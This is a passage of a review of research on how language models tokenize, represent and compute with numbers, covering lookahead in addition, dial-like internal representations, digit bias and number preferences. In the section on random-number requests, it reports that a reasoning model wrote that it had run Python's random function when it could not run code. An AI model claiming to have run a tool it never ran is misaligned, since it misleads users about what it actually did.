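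They tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact, here one digit of the answer, from a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). If a probe succeeds on new problems, the activations contain that fact in an accessible form. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.10.

With reversed numbers and digit-by-digit output, the probes could read the ones digit, which the model was about to write, but their last-layer accuracy for the tens and hundreds digits was 0.10 to 0.18. With whole-number output, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, although the ones digit was harder to read in models that used whole numbers for both input and output. These results varied with the output format, not the input format, so the probes separate the effects of the two more clearly than the best checkpoints' accuracies do.

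A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, since the model may encode it in a form the probe can't detect. Baeumel and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe with an extra layer, and its results for the model's last layer showed the same pattern.

### The lookahead problem

Reversing the digits removes the main difficulty of writing a sum from left to right, which is that the first digit the model writes can depend on the last column. In 4999 + 5001, the thousands digits add up to 9, so the answer starts with 9 unless a carry arrives from the hundreds. The hundreds and the tens also each add up to 9, so they pass on a carry only if they receive one. The ones add up to 10, which sends a carry through every column and makes the answer 10000. In 4999 + 5000, the ones add up to only 9, so there is no carry and the answer is 9999.

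The loss on the first digit still depends only on the first digit. Any computation on the lower columns has to develop as a by-product of getting that digit right, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that skills learned this way may be incomplete or fragile.

When they repeated their experiment in normal order, the models did compute ahead. In models with digit input and output, probe accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.29 for the second digit of the answer and from 0.10 to 0.13 for the third. In models with whole-number input and digit output, it rose from 0.12 to 0.69 for the second digit and from 0.18 to 0.56 for the third. A model with low probe accuracy for these digits can still answer correctly, because it needs to determine only whether the next column carries, not which digit that column produces.

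In normal order, the best checkpoints with digit output got every test sum right. Those with whole-number output scored 0.928–1.000 when the input was digits and 0.870–0.930 when it was whole numbers. These results fit the output account better than the reversed-order results do. The two experiments also give a rough idea of the noise. When both input and output are whole numbers, reversing the digits only renames the tokens, so the task is the same, but the best checkpoints averaged 0.853 in one experiment and 0.899 in the other.

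Published language models show signs of looking only a short way ahead when adding. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that a model writing a digit considers only the next column to the right. That column produces no carry if it adds up to 8 or less and always produces one if it adds up to 10 or more. If it adds up to 9, the carry depends on the column after it, so a model that looks no further has to guess. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so the answer must start with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the model can't tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

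Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both use single-digit tokenization, failed where this rule predicts they would. They usually got the first digit right, except when the tens digits added up to 9. The close carry errors of later models include this case.

The paper also predicts how often such a model should get the first digit right. Two digits can have 19 different sums, of which 18 settle the carry and one leaves a coin flip:

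(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 19 sums aren't equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits, flipping a coin in those cases would give 95% accuracy, and always guessing that there is no carry would give 95.5%. Gemma beat both figures, which suggests that it sometimes used information from beyond the next column. The kind of sum on which the models failed is better evidence for a short lookahead than their overall accuracy.

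Adding more numbers makes carries harder to anticipate. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, and nine of its 37 possible digit sums leave the carry to the next column ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28. The carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3 depending on the ones, so the answer could start with 8 or 9. The predicted accuracy for the first digit, calculated as before, is 87.8%. The measured accuracy of Mistral and Gemma fell roughly in line with the predictions as more numbers were added, but was somewhat below them for eight or more.

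Three-digit tokens reduce the number of places where the problem can occur, but they don't remove it. They also make each prediction harder, because Llama-3-8B has to produce all the digits of a token at once and can't put off the lower ones. At the boundary between two tokens, it failed in the same way as the single-digit models. It handled 111,721 + 111,435, where the hundreds add up to 11 and clearly send a carry into the first token. But it often failed on sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds add up to 9 and the carry starts in the tens. A six-digit answer has one such boundary with three-digit tokens and five with single digits.

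### Writing the lowest digit first

For several years, researchers had used reversed digits to avoid this problem. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained NanoGPT, a small GPT-style model, on three-digit addition. In normal order, accuracy leveled off slightly above 85% even with 10,000 examples. With reversed answers, the model learned to add perfectly. The paper's explanation is that a model writing the lowest digit first needs only two digits and a carry at each step, while one writing the highest digit first must compute a function of all the digits in both numbers.

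*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) confirmed the advantage of reversing the answer and found an alternative. In ordinary training, the model sees the correct earlier digits of an answer while it learns to predict the later ones. Hiding those digits during training made learning in normal order more efficient, though slightly less so than reversing the answer. The paper suggests that the leading digits had allowed a shortcut, since they reveal information about the digits that follow.

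*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that small transformers trained to add four numbers learned the higher digits before the lower ones, whichever order they wrote them in. So reversal may not work by making the model learn addition the way people do, column by column from the right.

### Evidence from larger models

Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the models in the controlled experiment, and they learn far more than three-digit sums. The argument about the task still applies, because the training loss covers one token at a time at any scale, but the size of the effect may differ. Nobody has yet varied input and output separately in a large model, and Baeumel and colleagues describe their evidence at that scale as indirect.

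In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that respond to a particular digit position in addition and subtraction. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which write a three-digit answer as one token, had largely separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds. To test whether these groups affected the answer, they copied the activations of one group from one problem into another. For example, copying the ones group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer from 578 to 573.

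Such swaps changed the answer as intended in 33–68.5% of additions in Llama 3 8B, depending on the digit, and in 15–33.5% in Llama 3 70B. Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, had a large group for the hundreds digit it was about to write, a smaller group for the tens digit that faded in later layers, and no group for the ones digit. This pattern is consistent with minimal computation with a one-digit lookahead. But Gemma was the only single-digit model in the study, and it differs from the others in much more than its tokenizer.

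The lookahead limit may not depend much on model size. The published version of the 2025 study *The Lookahead Limitation* reports the limit in all the models it tested, regardless of size. It is less clear whether the limit applies to newer models. In Dalton's tests, Olmo-3 solved nearly every sum in which a carry runs through all the digits. A model strictly limited to looking one digit ahead would get those sums right only by chance.

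Some models may also have more ability than they reliably use. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38% by intervening in its computation as it ran. This fits the idea that lookahead develops as a by-product and remains fragile. Fine-tuning (further training on the task) produced a new mechanism for complex cases, but the model still had trouble with numbers longer than those it had trained on.

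Current models also go through later training stages that score whole solutions, and many write out intermediate steps before answering. Both change what a model has to compute in one forward pass, and the small experiment did not include either.

### What this means for benchmarks

If the tokenizer changes the task, a difference between two models' arithmetic scores may partly reflect their tokenizers. To find out how often researchers take this into account, Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning published in 2024 and 2025 at four major language-processing conferences or in their companion volumes. They chose papers by keywords in the title, searched each one for "token" and read every match.

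Only 11 papers (9.2%) mentioned how the models they evaluated split numbers, and all 11 treated it as a matter of input. Another 83 (69%) compared single-digit and multi-digit models without noting the difference. Of the rest, 20 tested only one kind of model, and six included a model whose tokenizer Baeumel and colleagues couldn't determine. Baeumel and colleagues recommend that papers report number tokenization alongside parameter count and training data and, where possible, compare models that use the same scheme.

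The survey measures how common the omission is, not how many conclusions it affects. Baeumel and colleagues say the effect may be negligible in some papers and decisive in others. An unreported tokenizer doesn't invalidate a score, so someone who wants the model that adds most accurately can still rely on the ranking. The omission becomes a problem when a paper attributes a gap in scores to better reasoning.

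On broader benchmarks, the tokenizer's effect can be hard to distinguish from chance. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, analyzed models of 1 to 1.6 billion parameters that Meister had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. On four benchmarks, including the math word problems of GSM8K, scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as across repeated runs. Word problems usually involve short numbers and several steps of reasoning, so getting any single long answer right matters less than it does in a test of 20-digit addition.

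Comparing losses instead of scores doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers often divide a model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text, assuming this makes different tokenizers comparable. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that loss per byte is lower for some tokenizers than others even before training. On English web text, untrained models had the lowest loss per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Among the trained models, the correlation between loss per byte and GSM8K scores was only −0.30.

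Training models that differ only in their tokenizers gives a fairer comparison. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) did this in *TokSuite* with 14 existing tokenizers, including those of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, in models of about a billion parameters. But the tokenizers differ in vocabulary size and many other respects besides how they split numbers. The benchmark is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't test how well a model writes numbers itself.

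## How models represent numbers internally

A model has to learn from text that 47 is close to 48 and ends in the same digit as 37. Researchers studying what models learn about numbers have found an arrangement like a set of dials in their embeddings and activations, and it looks much the same in models with different tokenizers.

### Numbers as positions on dials

A clock face with ten marks, numbered 0 to 9, can represent a number's last digit. The hand starts at 0 and moves one mark for each number counted, so it points to 7 for 7, 17, 47 and 127. It returns to the same mark every ten numbers, so the dial has a period of 10. Two coordinates give the hand's position at 47, the cosine and sine of 2π × 47/10.

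Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three open-weight models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) represent the numbers from 0 to 99 with four such dials, plus a term that grows with the number. The dials have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For a number a, the formula is

activations ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

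C is a grid of fitted coefficients that converts these nine values into the model's thousands of activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a generalized helix because a point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix. The sine and cosine terms are called Fourier features, after the mathematics of breaking a pattern into waves.

On a dial, adding means turning. To add 38 to 47, start with each hand at 47 and turn it by the angle that stands for 38:

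| Period of the dial | 47 points to | 38 points to | After turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 47 | 38 | 85 |

The 100-mark dial has the same reading for 85 and 185, and the magnitude term separates the two. In principle, a model could do without the other three dials. But neighboring marks on the 100-mark dial are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 85 into 84 or 86. On the two-mark dial, 84 and 86 both point in the opposite direction from 85.

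Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models represent numbers as positions on circular dials because this protects against noise. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99 very well (R² = 0.997). But for sums below 100, adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

To test whether the models use the helix, researchers gave a model a problem such as 12 + 38, replaced its activations for 12 with the helix formula's activations for 47, and measured how much the model's score for 85 rose. In GPT-J's best layer, the real activations for 47 raised the score by an average of 8.34 points, and the formula's activations raised it by 7.21. Activations rebuilt from nine general-purpose components, chosen to capture as much variation as possible, raised it by 6.13, and those from a polynomial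 raised it by 3.09.

GPT-J adds in stages. A few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, copy the two helices to the final token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into scores for the possible answers. How the middle layers do the turning is unknown. They might use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

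but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama's behavior than of the other two models', and on three of five other tasks, including integer division, the formula did worse than the general-purpose components. It therefore describes addition better than it describes everything a model knows about numbers.

### Errors close in digits but not in size

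When GPT-J got a sum wrong, its answer was exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final step, in which GPT-J gives high scores to numbers 10 away from the correct answer. The dials help explain this, because numbers 10 apart, such as 75, 85 and 95, have the same position on three of the four dials. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, since those were no more common when the ones digits required a carry.

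In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the ones digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

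Each of those four answers has one wrong digit, so the important difference is which digit is wrong. If a model stored only a number's approximate size, noise would mostly produce answers a little above or below 833. Errors that can occur in any digit suggest that the model stores the digits separately.

Such errors can be very large. If a model writes a city's population as 7718281 instead of 2718281, it gets six of the seven digits right but is off by five million. If it writes 1999999 instead of 2000000, it gets every digit wrong but is off by only one.

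Llama's errors in comparing two numbers also suggest that it doesn't rely on approximate sizes. It had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. A model using approximate sizes should make the most errors when only the ones digits differ. Llama chose wrongly in 6% of cases when the ones digits differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed.

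Levy and Geva trained probes to read numbers below about 2,000 from the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One set of probes read each digit from a separate circle with ten evenly spaced points, one for each possible digit. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, these probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers not used in training in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe that read the whole value from a single circle with 2,000 points was right less than 1% of the time. Those points are only 0.18° apart, so the failure shows that the models don't store the value precisely on one circle, but they may still represent it in another way.

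Changing the circular representations of digits had a smaller effect. When Levy and Geva rotated the one for the tens digit by half a circle, which should change 375 to 325, Llama wrote exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time. About half of the results were close to it. Levy and Geva conclude that the digit representations affect the answer, but that the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

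These results limit how much of the problem tokenization can explain. Llama 3 reads and writes 833 as one token, so its tokenizer doesn't split the number into digits that the model could confuse. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but its probe results were almost the same. The base-10 pattern must come at least partly from the numbers in the training text.

A wrong digit doesn't always produce a large error, though. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplications. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random wrong digit. This would make sense if the model kept track of the digit modulo 2 but lost track of it modulo other numbers, but the paper did not examine the model's internals. It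 also found no such effect in Llama and Gemma models of similar size, which were much less accurate overall.

### The same periods in different models

Researchers can look for repeating patterns in how a model represents numbers by putting the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in order and applying a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. A peak at period 10 means that some part of the embedding tends to repeat every ten numbers.

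*Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system tested, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek V3, language models with other architectures, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A peak can therefore reflect word frequency alone.

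The paper distinguishes these peaks from usable remainders. A remainder is usable if a simple probe can recover it from the number's embedding, for division by 2, 5 or 10. The paper compares three networks of about 300 million parameters trained on the same text. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect classification.

| Representation | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Odd or even | Last digit |
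|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Number frequencies alone | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM's peak at 10 was even larger than the transformer's. The paper proves that a peak is necessary for usable remainders, but that no peak is large enough to guarantee them. A peak appears when the average embedding of numbers ending in 7 differs from the average for numbers ending in 6. But if the embeddings within each group vary much more than the averages do, the groups overlap and a probe can't tell them apart.

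Changing the training text had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one while keeping the overall frequencies the same, the peaks remained but the transformer's remainder scores fell to chance. When they swapped numbers between texts, the last-digit score fell from 85 to 29. Models evidently learn remainders from the words and other numbers around a number, not just from how often it occurs.

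Models can also learn to represent remainders from arithmetic, depending on the tokenizer, as the paper showed with models trained on six-digit addition. In a related experiment, the researchers kept three-digit tokens and varied the length of the sums. When the sums used numbers of up to nine digits, which need several tokens, the models learned to represent remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with both training algorithms tested. When the sums fit in a single token, the remainder scores stayed near chance, and the internal patterns varied with the algorithm and the random starting point.

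Carrying explains this. If the last groups of two long numbers are 723 and 512, they add up to 1,235, so the model writes 235 and carries 1. To get 235, it has to compute the remainder after dividing by 1,000, like a dial turning past its starting point. Single-token sums never exceed 999, so they don't wrap around.

The longer sums are also far more varied than the single-token problems, which number only about 500,000 and which the models saw roughly 1,000 times each. But a further experiment with other bases supports the explanation. Models trained on long sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead, while those trained in base 16, whose factors above 1 are all even, learned no usable remainders.

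### How similar the representations are

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. In every pair of models, the pattern of distances between number embeddings matched more closely than it did for a random sample of other tokens. The 63 strongest periods were also the same in all eight.

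That match is perfect partly because Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 as the largest number of periods on which all the models agreed. Shared periods are also weak evidence by themselves, since word frequencies produce them too. All eight models have a token for each number up to 999, so the comparison doesn't cover single-digit tokenization.

Their probes give stronger evidence. A probe built from waves of many periods recovered the exact value of numbers from 0 to 999 with over 90% accuracy in most tests, using ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Combining several periods can therefore recover whole values, even though Levy and Geva could not recover them from a single period. Probes trained on one layer usually worked on other layers, except the first and last.

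When a number spans several tokens, the model has to combine them. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the activations at a number's last token could be used to identify the token just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly in numbers of more than three tokens, and the token five places back was almost impossible to identify. The model may still be able to use the earlier tokens, because attention gives it access to the preceding text.

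Štefánik and colleagues also linked the wave pattern to arithmetic errors. Probes recovered the correct result from the activations more often when the model went on to answer correctly. When the model was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers shifted its activations toward the pattern for the correct one. This fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, depending on the model and layer.

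The shift shows that the pattern influences the answer, but not that a distorted pattern caused the original errors. It also isn't a practical fix, because the researchers had to know the right answer first. In a more suggestive test that didn't require knowing the answer, skipping layers that disrupted the pattern improved accuracy in four of six cases.

### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

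In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a single procedure that works for any pair of numbers, as the description of turning dials suggests. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a last digit, an even operand or a particular remainder. Rules like these can solve 226 − 68 in combination, though no single one is enough. If one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those ending in 8 and a third raises those below 165, only 158 is raised by all three.

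About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a rule they had defined. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

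In this account, errors come from weaker combined support for the correct answer, not from a shortage of applicable rules. Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more applicable rules on average than those it got right, but together those rules supported the correct answer less. Nikankin and colleagues caution that they defined the categories of rules themselves and that models with single-digit tokenization might work differently.

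The two accounts overlap considerably. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 8 can be described as a heuristic or as a detector for one position on a ten-mark dial. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a part and object only to treating them as the whole mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that turning dials may be one of several methods a model uses.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how both descriptions can fit the same neurons. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, as a heuristic would, but the neurons in a group together point to the right position on that group's dial. Switching off all 28 cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer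 cut it only to 86%.

Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model assigned more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, as the dial account predicts. Researchers still disagree about how much of arithmetic these periodic neurons explain, especially beyond the addition of small numbers.

### A visible pattern may not do the work

Llama 3.1 8B also arranges the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around the circle. The addition uses the same neurons as ordinary sums. When they copied the relevant activations from the month question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month. The circle was visible where the model processed "August"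 but not where it did the addition.

A probe can also succeed by detecting a related quantity instead of the intended one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe trained to find the 1 may be detecting the 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, therefore asked four questions about each pattern: whether a probe can read the quantity, whether the activations form a particular shape, whether that shape belongs to the quantity and not a related one, and whether changing it affects the answer.

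They applied these tests to two-digit addition and multiplication in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. Without adjusting the activations, probes could read the quantity in 89% of cases. They could test whether a shape belonged to a quantity in 1,330 cases. In 81% of these, the quantity appeared to inherit the shape from a related quantity, and only 46 of the 1,330 passed all four tests.

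The models may use more of the patterns than that count includes. Kumar and colleagues call it conservative, and inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as the rest. The shapes with the strongest support were variations on the helix, such as one whose radius changes with the number. The result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a mechanism from a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't refute the helix.

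Even representations that a model uses may not be enough for longer calculations. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes models in which the remainders of the numbers being added and of their sum became easier to read from the activations. The models' accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits.

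## Preferences for particular digits, numbers and scores

The errors described so far mostly come from failed calculations. Language models also show number preference, a tendency to produce certain digits or numbers more often than others whatever the question, even when there is nothing to calculate.

A tokenizer could contribute to a model's preference for certain numbers by giving some numbers their own token and splitting others. But researchers have found that models with the same tokenizer can prefer different numbers, so the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. They have also found models with different tokenizers that prefer the same number, probably because of something the models share, such as similar training text.

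### Small digits and Benford's law

In many collections of real-world numbers, such as populations and financial accounts, small first digits are much more common than large ones. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9. Steady growth can produce this pattern. A city of 1 million has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a city of 9 million needs to grow by only 11% before its population starts with a 1.

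*Benford's Curse* looks for this skew in training text and in what models write. The digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a public training corpus of 22.4 terabytes, roughly followed Benford's law. To test whether models had learned the skew, the researchers assembled seven kinds of problems, including multiplication, simple equations and number sequences, with more than 1,000 examples of each. The digits 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers.

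Six open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, all wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, for example, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo use multi-digit tokens and the other four models use single-digit tokens, so neither tokenization scheme alone can be responsible for the bias.

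The skew was stronger in the first wrong digit of an answer. If the correct answer is 5240 and the model writes 5140, the first wrong digit is 1. In Mistral 7B's wrong answers, these digits closely followed Benford's law. This suggests that a model defaults to common digits when its calculation doesn't determine the next digit. But digits that are balanced across all the answers may still be unbalanced at particular positions, so the size of the skew at the first error is less certain than the overall preference.

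The researchers traced the preference mainly to neurons in the later layers. They scored how strongly each neuron favored each digit and added up the scores for each digit. These totals correlated closely with the digits' frequencies in the corpus (r = 0.949). They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits.

This made the digit 1 less common. On problems that asked for the nearest whole-number root, its share of Mistral 7B's digits fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Accuracy changed little, by between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points across four models and four tasks.

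*Benford's Curse* nevertheless treats the answers that became correct as evidence that digit bias causes errors. In Qwen2.5 7B, the change corrected 5.05% of all answers to simple equations. Accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so the change must also have made about 4.4% of answers wrong. On root problems, it corrected 4.96% of answers and made about 5.8% wrong. Disturbing a model that is often wrong will fix some answers by chance, so these results are weak evidence that digit bias causes many errors.

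The paper does not show where the preference comes from. It does not claim that digit frequencies in the corpus cause it, since testing that would require changing the training text and retraining a model.

### Requests for random numbers

Picking a random number requires no calculation. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, in seven languages and at six temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly the software favors the most probable tokens when it picks the next one. There were 100 requests for each combination, or 75,600 in total.

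When choosing from 1 to 10, models most often chose 7, and GPT-4o mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 did so about 80% of the time. From 1 to 100, GPT-4o mini most often chose 47, 57, 42 and 73, the same four numbers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored in an earlier informal test. Most models never chose a number below 20 or above 90.

Tokenization explains little of this. Mistral 7B splits numbers into single digits and Llama 3.1 8B does not, but both usually chose 7, a single token in either model, when picking a number from 1 to 10. Favorites also changed with the language of the request, although the tokenizer stayed the same. Gemini 2.0 usually chose 3 from the range 1 to 5 when asked in Spanish and 1 when asked in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B favored 8 from the range 1 to 10 when asked in Chinese or Russian.

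These favorites also differ from the small digits that models overuse in arithmetic. Apart from Gemini 2.0 in Japanese, the models almost never chose 1, which they would have chosen often if they simply repeated the most common digits in their training text.

Coronado-Blázquez argues that models have instead learned what people write when they choose a number at random. In an informal survey of about 9,000 American students, 7 was the favorite from 1 to 10. In an online poll of 200,000 people, numbers containing a 7, such as 37 and 73, were popular choices from 1 to 100, while multiples of 10 were the least popular. The number 42 is famous from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. This explanation fits the results better than digit frequency does, but the study did not test it by changing the training text.

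Reasoning before answering did not remove the preferences. The choices of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 were among the most varied in the study, but still far from random. The model sometimes went through as many as 40 candidates before it answered. In more than 60% of its responses, it suggested using Python's random number function, which it could not run, and in many of these it wrote that it had run it. The number it settled on in its reasoning often differed from its final answer.

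### Odds that depend on wording

Sometimes the text determines how probable each answer should be. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) includes a prompt that describes a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and stops just before the color of a marble drawn from it. A model that followed the odds would give "red" and "blue" probabilities of about 50% each, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%.

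Researchers tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier on marble problems and similar short stories. They told the chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, to match the odds in the text. A rule that always assigns 70% to the larger group came closer to the right odds than any of these models. Most of the models put far too much probability on one option.

The models' choices depended partly on word order. GPT-4o mini often favored the first option in the prompt, while Llama 3.1 8B often favored the second. The words themselves also affected the choice. When the prompt mentioned white first, GPT-4o mini tended to choose the larger group, but when white came second, it tended to choose the other color regardless of the numbers.

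Lovering and colleagues also tested whether model error is related to how common the numbers are in text. They counted how often each number appears in Dolma, a public corpus of 3 trillion tokens, and took the gap in frequency between the two numbers in each problem. The table shows how that gap correlated with the model's error on marble problems. A positive value means the model did worse when one number was much more common than the other. Base models are the versions before chat training.

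| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.68 | +0.57 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +0.57 | +0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.71 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.61 | −0.55 |

In Mixtral and Gemma, the correlation changed sign. Both versions of each model split numbers the same way, so tokenization can't explain the change.

It is less clear that the frequency of the numbers explains it. Small numbers are more common in text, so a large gap in frequency often means the two counts are far apart. A model that puts all its probability on the larger group is nearly right when the counts are 12 and 97, where the correct figure is 89%, but badly wrong when they are 98 and 99. This alone could produce negative correlations in chat models. The base models assigned only 30–54% of their probability to the two colors, which makes their errors harder to interpret.

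### Whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9

Some language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The error is hard to classify because either tokenization or training text could plausibly explain it.

With three-digit tokenization, 9.11 and 9.9 become 9|.|11 and 9|.|9. A model that compares the last tokens as whole numbers will wrongly judge 9.11 to be larger, because 11 is larger than 9. In a 2026 survey, Ni classifies the error as a tokenization artifact for this kind of reason. If that is right, single-digit tokenization should help, because 9.11 becomes 9|.|1|1 and the first digit after the point is smaller than 9.

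The other explanations concern contexts in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program follows version 9.9, September 11 follows September 9, and verse 11 of a chapter follows verse 9. A model that has learned these orderings could make the mistake with any tokenizer.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied a similar problem, comparing 9.8 with 9.11, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model was wrong every time when the prompt labeled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", and 95% of the time in its normal chat format. It was right every time when the prompt gave the same question followed only by "Answer:". Each figure comes from 1,000 runs at a temperature of 0, where repeated runs of the same prompt should be nearly identical, so the results show only how the model handles these three prompts.

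The numbers have the same tokens in all three formats, so token boundaries can't cause the error on their own. Results for other pairs also suggest this. In all five pairs that Sandoval tested, comparing the last tokens as whole numbers would give the wrong answer.

| Pair | Last tokens | Answer in question-and-answer format |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 8 and 11 | Wrong |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 9 and 11 | Wrong |
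| 8.7 and 8.12 | 7 and 12 | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 85 and 9 | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 4 and 25 | Right |

Llama was wrong on only two of the five pairs. Both include a number ending in .11, which could point to the influence of a familiar date or some other context, but five pairs are too few to tell. Confusion with version numbers, like token boundaries, doesn't easily explain why Llama got only these two wrong, since version 8.12 also comes after version 8.7.

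Another possibility is that models store digits instead of values, as Levy and Geva's experiments with whole numbers suggest. But storing digits wouldn't by itself cause this error, because a model that correctly lined up the tenths would compare 1 with 8 and get the right answer.

Sandoval also copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 between the two prompt formats. Copying it from the successful format into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying it the other way produced the error. The prompt format therefore affects the answer at least partly through that layer. But the same intervention failed for 10.9 and 10.11, so it doesn't establish a general mechanism for comparing decimals. It also doesn't show whether the error comes from processing the numbers as versions, dates or verses.

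This evidence comes from a small model released in 2024. Ni still cites misjudging which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger as an example of an error that state-of-the-art models make, but an example doesn't show how often current models make that error.

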